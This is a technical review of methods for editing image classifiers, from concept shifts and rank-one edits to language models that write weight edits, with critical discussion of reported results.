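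An engineer can apply the shift in two ways. The first is at run time, with no training. The program computes the features $h$ of each new picture and adds $s$ if they resemble the class closely enough:

$$h' = h + \beta s, \qquad \beta = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \cos(h, \bar h_c) > 0.5\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The second way is to train a few weights until the network produces the shifted features by itself. Kim and Do average the features of a few snowy reference pictures, add $s$, and use the result as a fixed target $t_c$. They then minimise

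$$\sum_{x \,\in\, \text{class } c} \|h(x;\theta^{(e)}) - t_c\|^2$$

by changing only the feedforward layer and the normalisation in the last block. In ViT-B/32 these have 4.7 million weights, and training takes 1.2 seconds on one graphics processor. Unlike the 2021 edit, this one has no rank restriction and no key statistics to protect other behaviour.

### Results on the snowy vehicles

Kim and Do tested both versions on the snowy photographs from the 2021 work, using the image networks of three CLIP models. For the weight edit, they used five pictures per class as references and tested on the rest. One baseline, direct matching, follows the 2021 idea more closely by training the network to move each snowy picture's features towards those of ordinary pictures of the same class. Another trains on the correct labels, and a third replaces the snow direction with a random one of the same length.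 The table gives the average accuracy over the seven classes, followed by the standard deviation.

| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 55.2 ± 24.6% | 53.4 ± 29.9% | 60.2 ± 22.5% |
| Training on labels | 55.8 ± 48.4% | 55.8 ± 48.5% | 75.3 ± 15.5% |
| Random direction | 26.2 ± 23.0% | 16.2 ± 22.7% | 49.7 ± 26.1% |
| Direct matching | 72.0 ± 22.8% | 73.9 ± 23.5% | 74.6 ± 16.4% |
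| Snow shift at run time | 69.7 ± 2.6% | 72.2 ± 3.8% | 71.3 ± 3.2% |
| Snow shift in the weights | 72.7 ± 21.4% | 76.2 ± 21.2% | 78.3 ± 16.9% |

The weight version gained between 17.5 and 22.8 percentage points, or roughly 18 to 24 more correct labels on the approximately 105 test pictures that remain after removing the references. This is a clear improvement. The random direction did poorly, which shows that a shift of the same size helps only if it points the right way.

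The ranking of the methods is much less certain. The weight version led direct matching on all three networks, by 0.7, 2.3 and 3.7 points, or about one, two and four pictures. The spread between classes is 16 to 24 points, so a modest change in one class could reverse the order. For example, four more correct pictures in a class of 15 would raise direct matching's average by 3.8 points, enough to erase the largest lead. The networks were also tested on the same pictures, so they are not three independent trials. Comparing the methods class by class would be more informative than comparing their averages.

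The two methods should give similar results. With $\lambda = -1$, the target $t_c$ is close to the average features of ordinary buses, so both methods train the model to represent snowy buses like ordinary ones. The main difference is that one uses an average as the target and the other uses individual pictures.

The run-time shift's spread of about 3 points probably measures something other than variation between classes, such as variation between repeated runs. With 20 pictures per class and 70% accuracy, chance alone would produce a spread of about 10 points between classes, even if the network were equally good at all of them. The small figure is therefore weak evidence that the shift treats the classes far more evenly.

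Training on labels gave an average of 55.8% with a spread of 48 points, almost the largest spread possible at that average. Four classes near 100% and three near zero would produce it. On ViT-L/14, however, the same method did slightly better than direct matching.

### Results on written words

The shift for written words works the same way, with "object with text" in place of "snowy object". Kim and Do took the pictures of household objects from the "iPod" test and made 15 versions per class by adding digital text, rotating, cropping and changing colours. They used four pictures as references and set $\lambda = -1.5$, which moves the features past the average of the clean pictures.

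| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures, before the edit | 75.0 ± 38.2% | 100 ± 0.0% | 100 ± 0.0% |
| With text, before the edit | 48.9 ± 38.2% | 76.7 ± 33.1% | 38.9 ± 19.4% |
| Training on labels | 80.0 ± 34.2% | 66.7 ± 47.1% | 98.8 ± 2.5% |
| Random direction | 41.1 ± 30.7% | 74.4 ± 38.6% | 33.3 ± 21.4% |
| Direct matching | 97.7 ± 3.1% | 91.1 ± 8.3% | 87.8 ± 13.0% |
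| Text shift at run time | 88.9 ± 22.0% | 98.9 ± 2.5% | 93.3 ± 7.7% |
| Text shift in the weights | 98.9 ± 2.5% | 99.0 ± 2.5% | 93.3 ± 6.7% |

Both versions of the shift recovered most of the lost accuracy, but training on labels was best on ViT-L/14. The weight version beat direct matching by about one picture on ViT-B/16 and by 5.5 and 7.9 points on the other two networks. However, many of the pictures are altered copies of the same few photographs, so 90 pictures provide much less evidence than 90 separate photographs would. Some test pictures may even be copies of a reference.

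The ViT-B/16 result also suggests that the edit does more than make the network ignore text. Before the edit, the network recognised 75.0% of the clean objects. Afterwards, it recognised 98.9% of the objects with text on them. Ignoring the text should at best bring accuracy back to the clean level, so the edit must also have made the network better at recognising these particular objects, or more inclined to predict their labels. The paper doesn't report how often the edited network gives those labels to other objects.

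### One rule for all classes, or one class at a time?

The 2021 snow edit used one police van and was tested on seven other classes. Kim and Do instead use pictures of the affected class at every stage. They build the direction from snowy and ordinary buses, open the gate for pictures that resemble buses, and train the weights on pictures labeled "school bus". Their results therefore show that the method can correct a class for which the engineer has examples, but not that one correction also works for other classes, such as fire trucks and scooters. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) is better designed to test this, because it measures robustness separately on classes inside and outside the training set.

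A run-time shift can't easily work as a general rule, because of how the last layer computes its scores. The score of class $j$ is $w_j \cdot h$, so after the shift it is

$$w_j \cdot (h + s) = w_j \cdot h + w_j \cdot s.$$

The second term doesn't depend on the picture, so without the gate, the method only adds a fixed number to the score of each class, like changing the biases of the last layer. CLIP also rescales the features to length 1, but this multiplies all of a picture's scores by the same factor, so their order doesn't change.

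Suppose the snow shift adds 0.5 to the "school bus" score and subtracts 0.6 from the "snowplough" score. A snowy school bus that scored 2.0 for "school bus" and 2.4 for "snowplough" then scores 2.5 and 1.8, so the network labels it correctly. But a real snowplough that scored 2.2 for "school bus" and 3.0 for "snowplough" then scores 2.7 and 2.4, so the network now labels it a school bus.

The gate prevents this mistake if the snowplough's features are different enough from the average bus. But it tests for the class rather than for snow, so a bus on a dry road passes the gate and has a snow component subtracted that it never had. A bus so deep in snow that its features no longer resemble a bus fails the gate and gets no correction. The overlap factor of a rank-one edit instead makes the change large for keys that resemble snow and small for others, whatever the object. One could give the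 run-time shift a similar gate by measuring how far the features extend in the snow direction, and test it with a snow direction taken only from police vans.

### Why other classes might be unaffected

Kim and Do argue that changing one class leaves the others alone because of neural collapse, a pattern that often appears late in the training of a classifier. The features of each class gather tightly around their average, and the averages spread out so that every pair is equally far apart. If $\mu$ is the centre of all the averages and $u_c = \bar h_c - \mu$, then for $K$ classes

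$$\cos(u_c, u_{c'}) = -\frac{1}{K-1} \quad \text{for every pair } c \neq c'.$$

With 10 classes this is −0.11, and with 1,000 it is −0.001, so the directions are almost at right angles. The argument also assumes that all classes had nearly the same average before training and that their common centre moved little. The class vector $\kappa_c$ is then close to $u_c$, so moving a picture's features along it barely changes how strongly they point towards any other class.

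Kim and Do checked these assumptions for ViT-B/32 on five datasets of 10 to 47 classes, and the cosines were within 0.01 of the predicted values. They didn't check them for the ImageNet classifiers used for snow and written words.

The larger problem is that the argument concerns class vectors, while the snow shift is a difference between two versions of one class. If neural collapse were complete, snowy and ordinary buses would have the same features, and the shift would be zero. There would also be no errors to correct. The errors exist because snow moves the features towards "snowplough":

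$$(w_{\text{snowplough}} - w_{\text{bus}})\cdot(\bar h_{\text{snowy bus}} - \bar h_{\text{bus}}) > 0.$$

A shift that reverses this movement has to lower the "snowplough" score relative to the "bus" score. Only the gate, or training that takes other classes into account, can keep the shift from causing real snowploughs to be misclassified.

The protection sometimes failed even for whole classes. In another experiment, Kim and Do made networks forget a class by subtracting 1.5 times its class vector. On handwritten digits, the weight version erased the chosen class from ViT-B/32 and left accuracy on the others at 99.6%. But on RESISC45, a set of aerial pictures in 45 classes, accuracy on the other classes fell from 96.1% to an average of 65.4%. The cosines on that dataset matched the prediction to two decimal places, so a failure of neural collapse doesn't explain the damage. A more likely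 cause is that the training error includes only pictures of the target class, so nothing stops the new weights from changing the other classes' features.

### Patterns from a sparse autoencoder

To build a snow shift, someone has to know that snow is the problem. *SALVE* instead searches the network's features for patterns, without labels for the concepts. Flovik (2025) records the features $A$ that enter the last layer for many pictures and trains a sparse autoencoder on them. This is a small network that converts each list of features into a new list $Z$ and then reconstructs the original as $\hat A$. Its training minimises

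$$\|A - \hat A\|_F^2 + \lambda_1\|Z\|_1.$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second pushes most entries of $Z$ towards zero, so that each picture is represented by only a few patterns. Flovik then averages $Z$ over the pictures in each class to find that class's dominant pattern, and looks at which parts of a picture activate that pattern.

To suppress a pattern, Flovik permanently shrinks weights in the last layer, as in the tower example. The published comparison is with run-time steering, which adds a fixed multiple of the pattern to the features. At the last layer, the important difference between the two methods is how the change depends on the picture, not whether it is permanent. Shrinking all the weights that multiply feature $j$ has the same effect as shrinking feature $j$ at run time, and adding a fixed shift at run time has the same effect as permanently changing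 the biases.

| Method | Change in the score of class $i$ for features $h$ |
|---|---|
| Fixed shift $s$ | $w_i \cdot s$ |
| Weak suppression with *SALVE* | $-\alpha\sum_j \lvert c_j\rvert\, w_{ij}h_j$ |
| Rank-one edit along the key $k$ | $(v_{*i} - w_i\cdot k)\,\dfrac{k\cdot h}{k\cdot k}$ |

Here $c_j$ is the contribution of feature $j$ to the pattern, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit. A fixed shift applies the same change to every picture. *SALVE* changes a score more when the pattern's features are strong, and the rank-one edit changes it more when the picture resembles the one that supplied the key. *SALVE* also weakens these features when they are active for other reasons, because it shrinks whole features, not just the part that belongs to the pattern.

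A run-time shift is easy to switch off, but everyone who uses the network must run the extra code and keep the class averages for the gate. A weight edit is saved in the network's weights and adds no computation per image, but undoing it requires a copy of the old weights.

The rank-one edit removed "church" from the ten-class ResNet-18 with few side effects, and Flovik found that *SALVE* and run-time steering worked about equally well. This task doesn't distinguish the methods well, because lowering the bias for "church" far enough would also remove the class without changing the predictions for almost all other pictures. A harder test would be to suppress snow and measure accuracy on vehicles and skis.

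*SALVE* also removed "church" from a ViT-B/16 with little effect on the other nine classes, but Flovik didn't try the rank-one edit on that model. *X-Edit* (2026) brings closed-form weight edits to vision transformers to correct errors on medical images. It restricts the change to a null space, a set of input directions that the protected keys don't use. This makes its algebra closer to that of the 2021 method than *SALVE*'s or a class vector's is.

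To measure how much a class relies on its dominant pattern, Flovik computes the strength $\alpha$ at which the class's score, without its bias, reaches zero. In the ResNet-18, this roughly matched the strength at which accuracy on the class fell to 50%. In the vision transformer, accuracy fell much earlier. Flovik suggests that the transformer's features lie in a more curved space and that its scores are less decisive. But the point at which a score reaches zero is arbitrary, because adding the same vector to every class's weights changes all the scores equally, which moves that point without changing any prediction. The margin over the next class would be a more reliable measure.

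How a classifier was trained affects how well such edits work. Ten autoencoders with different random starting values found different sets of patterns, but suppressing the dominant pattern had nearly the same effect each time. Changing the training of the ResNet-18 made a larger difference. When Flovik fine-tuned it with 8 to 16 images per step, every class was easy to suppress, but with 64 to 128, only some classes could be suppressed completely. Two networks with the same design and similar accuracy may therefore respond quite differently to the same edit.

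### Switching off a cue for every class

Snow occurs with many classes, so a pattern that dominates one class is a poor target for repairing a rule about snow. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) instead looks for the misleading cue itself. It traces which features lead to a prediction in seven ImageNet classes with known spurious cues, and finds the cue's feature from a single picture per class. Switching that feature off reduced the model's reliance on the cue with little loss of overall accuracy.

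*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) does something similar for backgrounds in CLIP's ViT-B/32. It identifies the concepts the network uses for water and land in training pictures and removes them automatically. Of the methods compared, this gave the best accuracy on waterbirds over land, the hardest combination for the network. As a control, the paper also removes the same number of randomly chosen active concepts, to check that the gain came from finding the right ones.

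For written words, a correction can target the same attention heads whatever the object is. *Dyslexify* (2025) shows that information about the word reaches CLIP's class token abruptly in the second half of the layers. Attention layers add this information, while feedforward layers tend to remove or obscure it. Switching off the heads that add it therefore blocks the word before the network compares the picture with any label. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) adjusts the strength of such heads at run time. Across five sizes of CLIP and four benchmarks, this recovered up to 46.9 points of accuracy on objects with misleading text, with little loss of accuracy on clean pictures.

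Changing the heads is closer to rewriting a rule than the class-by-class shifts are, because one change applies to both teapots and vases. But it only removes a cue. For a car in snow, switching off the snow features might stop the network from predicting "snowplough", but it wouldn't restore the evidence that a visible road normally provides. The 2021 edit is meant to do both by giving snow the features of road. None of these transformer experiments tests that replacement on classes without examples.

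## Can language models write the edits themselves?

In all the methods so far, a researcher chose the formula or training procedure that produced the edit. In November 2026, researchers began to leave that choice to language models. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) named the practice in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. A general-purpose language model inspects another network, reasons about what the network's parts compute and writes new weights without using gradients. In the paper's best-known experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of the weights of a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%.

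Finding that small edit took 80 runs of Python code over 20.3 hours, with a budget of 50 test requests that could each contain hundreds of examples, as Franzen (2026) reports in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, points out that Astra worked from raw weights alone, with no code and no way to run the network, in only three of the experiments. Those networks had between 17,000 and 172,000 weights. Qwen often repeated itself until it ran out of space, and Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, explains that the gain in mathematics came from reducing this repetition. Astra could hardly improve Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeats itself.

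The edit has a familiar form. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, show that it pushes the features along a fixed direction $u$, with a strength that depends linearly on the current features. For a key $k$, such an edit changes the output by

$$\Delta W k = u\,(a^\top k),$$

which is a rank-one edit with $\Delta W = ua^\top$. What Astra added was the search for $u$ and for the places to apply it.

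To edit a classifier, a language model has to know which features respond to which concept, and raw weights are a poor guide to this. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 all the weights of small convolutional networks as text. Opus correctly found that the last layer of a CIFAR-10 network separates vehicles from animals. But when Ahmed changed the order of the classes, Opus still assumed the usual order and misidentified every pair of classes it interpreted. It also mistook networks trained on pictures of fast food for CIFAR-10 networks. Most of these results come from single runs, but they suggest that a language model editing a classifier should be able to run it on pictures and measure the response.

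### Editing image classifiers on request

Timo Ropinski and Sebastian Kranz gave language models this ability in *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*. Five language models made more than 2,600 attempts to edit ResNets and vision transformers. Each attempt dealt with one request of the following kinds:

- Move a concept to another class. On Waterbirds, for example, a species of land bird should count as a water bird. On CIFAR-100, one of the 100 fine classes should move to another of the 20 broad classes that contain them.
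- Fix a confusion, where the network labels many pictures of one class as another. These requests use CIFAR-100 and Entity-30, a set of 30 broad classes made from ImageNet.
- Fix a subgroup, such as sketches of one class in PACS, a dataset that mixes sketches with other styles of picture.

The language model receives measurements of how the network responds to images, but not the images themselves. The measurements cover five or eight support images, which carry the desired label, and 64 reference images, whose predictions should not change. The language model may run the network on these images up to 20 times, read weights up to 30 times and edit them up to eight times. Each reading returns at most 512 numbers, and each edit changes at most 65,536 weights. The language model can't compute gradients or add layers. A typical attempt by Astra or Opus took about three minutes.

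Ropinski and Kranz then tested each edited network on images that the language model had no access to, and computed

$$\text{net score} = \text{success} - \text{side effect}.$$

For a request to move a concept, success is the share of its test images that get the new label, and the side effect is the share of all other test images whose prediction changes. For the two kinds of repair, success is the share of targeted errors the edit corrects, and the side effect is the share of correct predictions outside the target group that become wrong.

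The table gives scores for networks with standard training and for networks trained with two methods that prepare them for editing. The next part explains both methods.

| Request, data and network | Astra: standard | Astra: Editable Neural Networks | Astra: Edit-Ready Training | Opus: standard | Opus: Editable Neural Networks | Opus: Edit-Ready Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move, Waterbirds, ResNet-18 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
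| Move, Waterbirds, ViT-B/16 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Move, CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Move, CIFAR-100, ViT-B/16 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Confusion, CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Confusion, CIFAR-100, ViT-B/16 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Confusion, Entity-30, ResNet-50 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
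| Subgroup, PACS, ResNet-18 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Subgroup, PACS, ViT-B/16 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Mean | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

On standard networks, both language models did well at fixing sketches and at moving CIFAR-100 classes, but badly on Waterbirds and Entity-30. Waterbirds is probably hard because its networks learn only two classes. Training rewards the networks for giving all land birds similar features, so a single species may have few features of its own for an edit to use. The number of classes can't be the whole explanation, since Entity-30 has 30 and is about as hard. Most scores in the table come from only eight or nine attempts, so small differences between them mean little.

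The net score also makes the edits look more precise than they are, because it gives equal weight to rates measured on groups of very different sizes. In one of Opus's best results, moving a CIFAR-100 class in a standard ViT-B/16, success was 0.84 and the side effect was 0.029. The standard CIFAR-100 test set has 100 images of each fine class and 9,900 others. At these rates, the edit gives 84 images the requested label but also changes the predictions for about 287 images it should have left alone.

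The edits also lowered overall accuracy. Averaged over all nine settings, it ended 3 to 4 percentage points below the unedited network's with every training method. The first edit made most of the requested change and also caused the largest drop in accuracy, about 10 points for Opus. Later edits recovered part of that loss. When an edit moves a concept, the accuracy measure counts the requested change as an error, but this explains at most one point of the drop on CIFAR-100. Fixing confusions lowered accuracy less, by between 0.2 and 1.0 points for Opus on standard networks. The 2021 benchmark of restyled images excluded any setting that lowered accuracy by more than 0.25 points, so most of these edits would have exceeded its limit.

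### Training a network to be easier to edit

Standard training gives a network no reason to represent each concept in a way that a small edit can isolate. Ropinski and Kranz therefore rehearse edits while the network is still learning, a method they call Edit-Ready Training. They first looked at the edits that Opus made in a pilot study, and found that it mostly changed the last layer in a simple way. A formula can imitate this:

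$$W' = W_0 + \beta\,(e_t - e_y)\,d^\top.$$

$W_0$ is the last layer's matrix before the edit, $y$ is the concept's current class, and $t$ is its new one. The vector $e_t$ has a 1 in the row of class $t$ and zeros elsewhere, and $e_y$ is the same for class $y$. The direction $d$ comes from the contrast $\mu_S - \mu_R$, the average features of the support images minus those of the reference images. In one version, $d$ is 1 for the eight features with the largest contrast and 0 for the rest. In the other, $d$ is the whole contrast scaled to length 1, and $W_0$ is a copy of the matrix with every class's dependence on $d$ already removed.

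The step size $\beta$ should be just large enough for the support images to prefer the new class by a margin of 1. If $m_S$ is the average margin by which they prefer the old class,

$$\beta = \frac{m_S + 1}{2\,\mu_S^\top d},$$

apart from limits that keep $\beta$ between 0 and 10 and stop the denominator from becoming too small.

In an example network with three features and two classes, the row for "land bird" is $(1,0,0)$ and the row for "water bird" is $(0,1,0)$. The species to move to "water bird" has the features $(2,0,3)$, so it scores 2 for "land bird" and 0 for "water bird". If the reference average is $(1,1,0)$, the contrast is $(1,-1,3)$. Keeping only the largest entry gives $d = (0,0,1)$, and the step size is $\beta = (2+1)/(2\cdot 3) = 0.5$. The edited rows are $(1,0,-0.5)$ and $(0,1,0.5)$.

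| Bird | Features | Land, water before | Land, water after | Label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species to move | (2, 0, 3) | 2, 0 | 0.5, 1.5 | Water bird |
| Land bird without the third feature | (2, 0, 0) | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | Land bird |
| Land bird with much of the third feature | (2, 0, 2.4) | 2, 0 | 0.8, 1.2 | Water bird |

The last bird changes its label by accident. Its share of the edit is $d^\top h / d^\top \mu_S = 2.4/3 = 0.8$, where $h$ is its list of features. This is the overlap factor again, now in the last layer. With the same initial margin of 2, any land bird with a factor above two thirds would move as well. A smaller $\beta$ of 0.4 would move the species and leave this bird alone, but only narrowly, with margins of 0.4 and 0.08. To separate such birds more safely, the network has to represent them more differently, and that is what the rehearsal is meant to achieve:

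1. Pick a concept $s$ of class $y$ and a target class $t$, and compute the temporary matrix $W'$ from four support images.
2. Check whether four other images of $s$, the query images, now get the label $t$.
3. Check whether the predictions for reference images have stayed the same.
4. Adjust all the network's weights to improve both results along with ordinary accuracy, and discard $W'$.

The training minimises

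$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda_e\,\mathbb{E}_Q\,\text{CE}(W'f(x)+b,\,t) + \lambda_l\,\mathbb{E}_R\,\text{KL}(p(x)\,\|\,p'(x)).$$

The first term is the usual classification error. The second is the error on the query images $Q$ when their label is $t$, where $f(x)$ is the features of image $x$ and $b$ is the biases. The third measures how much the predicted probabilities for the reference images $R$ change from their old values $p$ to their new values $p'$. The constants $\lambda_e$ and $\lambda_l$ balance the three terms. The networks in the table were not trained on edits to the bird species or CIFAR-100 classes that the language models later moved.

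Edit-Ready Training raised the mean score by 0.12 for both Astra and Opus, and almost all of the gain came from the hard cases. Opus also needed much smaller edits. On Waterbirds with a ResNet-18, the typical size of its change to the last layer fell from 7.5 to 1.4. Weaker language models gained less. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash went from 0.67 to 0.70 on the eight settings it completed, Gemma-4-26B went from 0.31 to 0.37, and GLM-5.3-Flash stayed at about 0.5. None of these three changes is statistically reliable.

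The idea of training for editability is older. *Editable Neural Networks* (Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues, 2020) simulated corrections of up to ten gradient descent steps during training, and trained the network so that they succeeded and changed few other predictions. On CIFAR-10, correcting one image changed the error rate of a standard ResNet-18 by 1.77 points on average, and that of an editable one by 0.86 points. Both networks had an error rate of about 6.3% before the correction. On ImageNet, training an existing block of a ResNet-18 to be editable reduced the change only from 3.89 to 3.78 points, but adding a new layer and editing only that layer reduced it to 0.57.

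For their comparison, Ropinski and Kranz limited the older method's rehearsed gradient steps to the last layer, which makes the two methods similar. As in the earlier fine-tuning example, a gradient step of size $\eta$ on one support image with features $h$ changes the last layer by $\eta\,(e_t - p)\,h^\top$, where $p$ is the list of predicted probabilities. If the network is nearly certain of class $y$, then $p \approx e_y$, and the change has the same form as the rehearsed edit above, with $h$ in place of $d$. The methods still differ because $h$ includes the features that most pictures share, while the contrast subtracts them. Subtracting them should reduce side effects, for much the same reason that the key statistics do in a rank-one edit. In the experiments, though, Edit-Ready Training led the older method by only 0.03 for Astra and 0.04 for Opus, and neither difference is statistically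 significant.

Preparing a network for editing requires extra training, which editing a finished network avoids. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) notes that one has to repeat this training for every network, and that the result may not make the same predictions as the original. Edit-Ready Training did change the predictions. Before any edit, it had raised the accuracy of the ResNet-18 on Waterbirds from 87.5% to 91.4% and lowered that of the ViT-B/16 on PACS from 90.0% to 85.0%. It also didn't improve the edits to the ViT-B/16 on PACS. Ropinski and Kranz suggest trying a few edits on the standard network first, since the gain from Edit-Ready Training was largest where those edits went badly.

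### Two labels or every class

The language models could change any layer but almost always changed the last one. Astra edited the last layer's weights in 291 of 292 attempts and Opus in 296 of 308. Opus typically changed only the rows for the old and new classes, and only 2% to 8% of the features in each row. Astra made smaller changes to many more features. Nearly all the remaining edits shifted a bias just before the last ReLU of a ResNet-18, which is also near the end of the network.

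Such an edit suits the requests, because each request names a class that the pictures should move to. It doesn't suit the snow problem. Suppose a language model gets pictures of police vans in snow that the network labels "snowplough", and writes an edit of the two-row form. For a picture with features $h$, the scores then change by

$$\Delta z_{\text{police van}} = \beta\,d^\top h, \qquad \Delta z_{\text{snowplough}} = -\beta\,d^\top h, \qquad \Delta z_j = 0 \text{ for every other class } j.$$

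The edit makes snow count as evidence for police vans, as fine-tuning on that label does, so the prediction for a school bus in snow can change from "snowplough" to "police van". In an ImageNet network, the edit leaves 998 of the 1,000 rows unchanged, so those classes don't regain the evidence that a visible road would have given them.

Changing more rows helps only in part. Suppose that snow adds a vector $s$ to the features entering the last layer, and that road would have added $r$. For the network to treat snow as road, the change $\Delta W$ has to satisfy

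$$\Delta W s = W(r - s),$$

so the score of each class $j$ must move by its own amount, $w_j \cdot (r-s)$. A rank-one edit of all the rows can do this, as long as $r$ and $s$ are the same in every picture. They probably aren't. By the last layer, the network has combined the ground with whatever stands on it, and road under a racing car may activate different features from road under a school bus. An edit in the middle of the network replaces the features of the ground before most of this happens. The later layers then work out what road contributes to each class, including classes for which the engineer has no pictures.

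The rules of the experiment also discouraged such edits. A language model could change at most 524,288 weights (eight edits of 65,536 each), but a late convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 has 2,359,296, as does each of the two matrices in a feedforward layer of ViT-B/16. A rank-one edit like the one made for snow generally changes every weight in its layer, so a language model could have written at most 22% of it. The preference for the last layer therefore reflects these requests and limits, and is weak evidence of whether a language model could write a mid-network edit if asked for one.

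### Does the job need a language model?

Language models can make precise changes deep inside a vision model when the fault is there. In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026), the faults are accidents of the kind that happen when someone moves a model to a new system. The colour channels may arrive in the wrong order, for instance, or a converter may flip the small grids of weights in a convolutional layer. Claude Opus 5.5 could read all the weights and run the model up to 50 times. In most rounds, nobody told it whether there was a fault. Since the researchers had the intact model, they could measure how much of the lost score $s$ an edit restored:

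$$\text{recovery} = \frac{s_{\text{edited}} - s_{\text{faulty}}}{s_{\text{intact}} - s_{\text{faulty}}}.$$

Opus repaired 123 of 162 faulty models, counting a recovery of at least 0.8 as a repair, and edited none of the 21 intact ones.

Li and colleagues then wrote an ordinary script for the same job, using what they had learned from the faults and from Opus's solutions. The script tries a list of known repairs and keeps those that raise the score on labelled images. They also invented five new kinds of fault that the script didn't cover.

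| Faulty models | Repaired by the script | Repaired by Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, known kinds of fault | 23 of 33 | 26 of 33 |
| Object detection, known kinds of fault | 7 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| Segmentation, new kinds of fault | 4 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

On the 48 models with known kinds of fault, the script repaired 30, nearly as many as Opus's 33. The script had an advantage here because its writers knew the faults and Opus didn't. On new faults, Opus had the advantage because the researchers chose faults that they knew the script couldn't handle. They acknowledge that adding five entries to the script's list would have repaired them. The language model's advantage is therefore in diagnosing the fault, since a script can usually compute the edit once somebody knows what is wrong.

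This diagnosis often relied on a record that many convolutional networks carry. Their normalisation layers store the variance $v_c$ that each feature $c$ had during training. Comparing it with the variance $\hat v_c$ on new images gives a measure of how abnormal layer $\ell$ is:

$$d_\ell = \operatorname*{median}_c\left|\log\frac{\hat v_c}{v_c}\right|.$$

The fault is probably in the first layer where this jumps. ViT-B/16 does not store these statistics. In a separate test, Opus repaired 4 of 12 faulty copies of ViT-B/16 and wrongly declared 4 others intact. When the researchers supplied the missing statistics, Opus repaired 8 of 12 and did not declare any faulty copy intact.

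A bad prediction rule is harder to find this way. If a network learned in training to label snowy cars "snowplough", its stored statistics come from that same training, so there may be no abnormal layer to find. The rule also has no known inverse, unlike a flipped grid of weights, which can be flipped back. The closest evidence comes from small clinical networks that had learned planted flaws from their training data. *Weight Space Programming for Vision Language Model Repair* (2026) reports that a language model repaired most of these flaws by changing a few weights, while fine-tuning changed nearly all the weights.

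Li and colleagues conclude that anyone who tests a language model as an editor should also test a script built for the same job. The main results of Ropinski and Kranz lack this comparison, although each of their requests already states what is wrong and what the label should be. Their preliminary tests allow a rough comparison, because Ropinski and Kranz used six simple scripts in them to choose which training methods to study. On standard ResNet-18 networks for Waterbirds, the scripts averaged 0.36 to 0.39, close to Astra's 0.40 and Opus's 0.41. On Edit-Ready networks that had rehearsed the species to be moved, the scripts averaged 0.76 after full training, Opus 0.72 and Astra 0.57. Two of the six scripts have an advantage there because they make the same edits that this training rehearses. On standard CIFAR-100 networks, the language models scored 0.64 and 0.68, and the scripts averaged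 0.36 to 0.38. These figures come from separate training runs, and the mean over six scripts understates the best of them.

The 2021 procedure is the baseline for judging a language model's concept-level edits. A fair test would give both the same photograph of a police van on a road, with the same snowy copy, and let both rewrite a whole layer in the middle of the network. Testing the edited classifier on the photographs of fire trucks, scooters and traffic lights in real snow could then show whether the language model had changed the rule or only the label for police vans.
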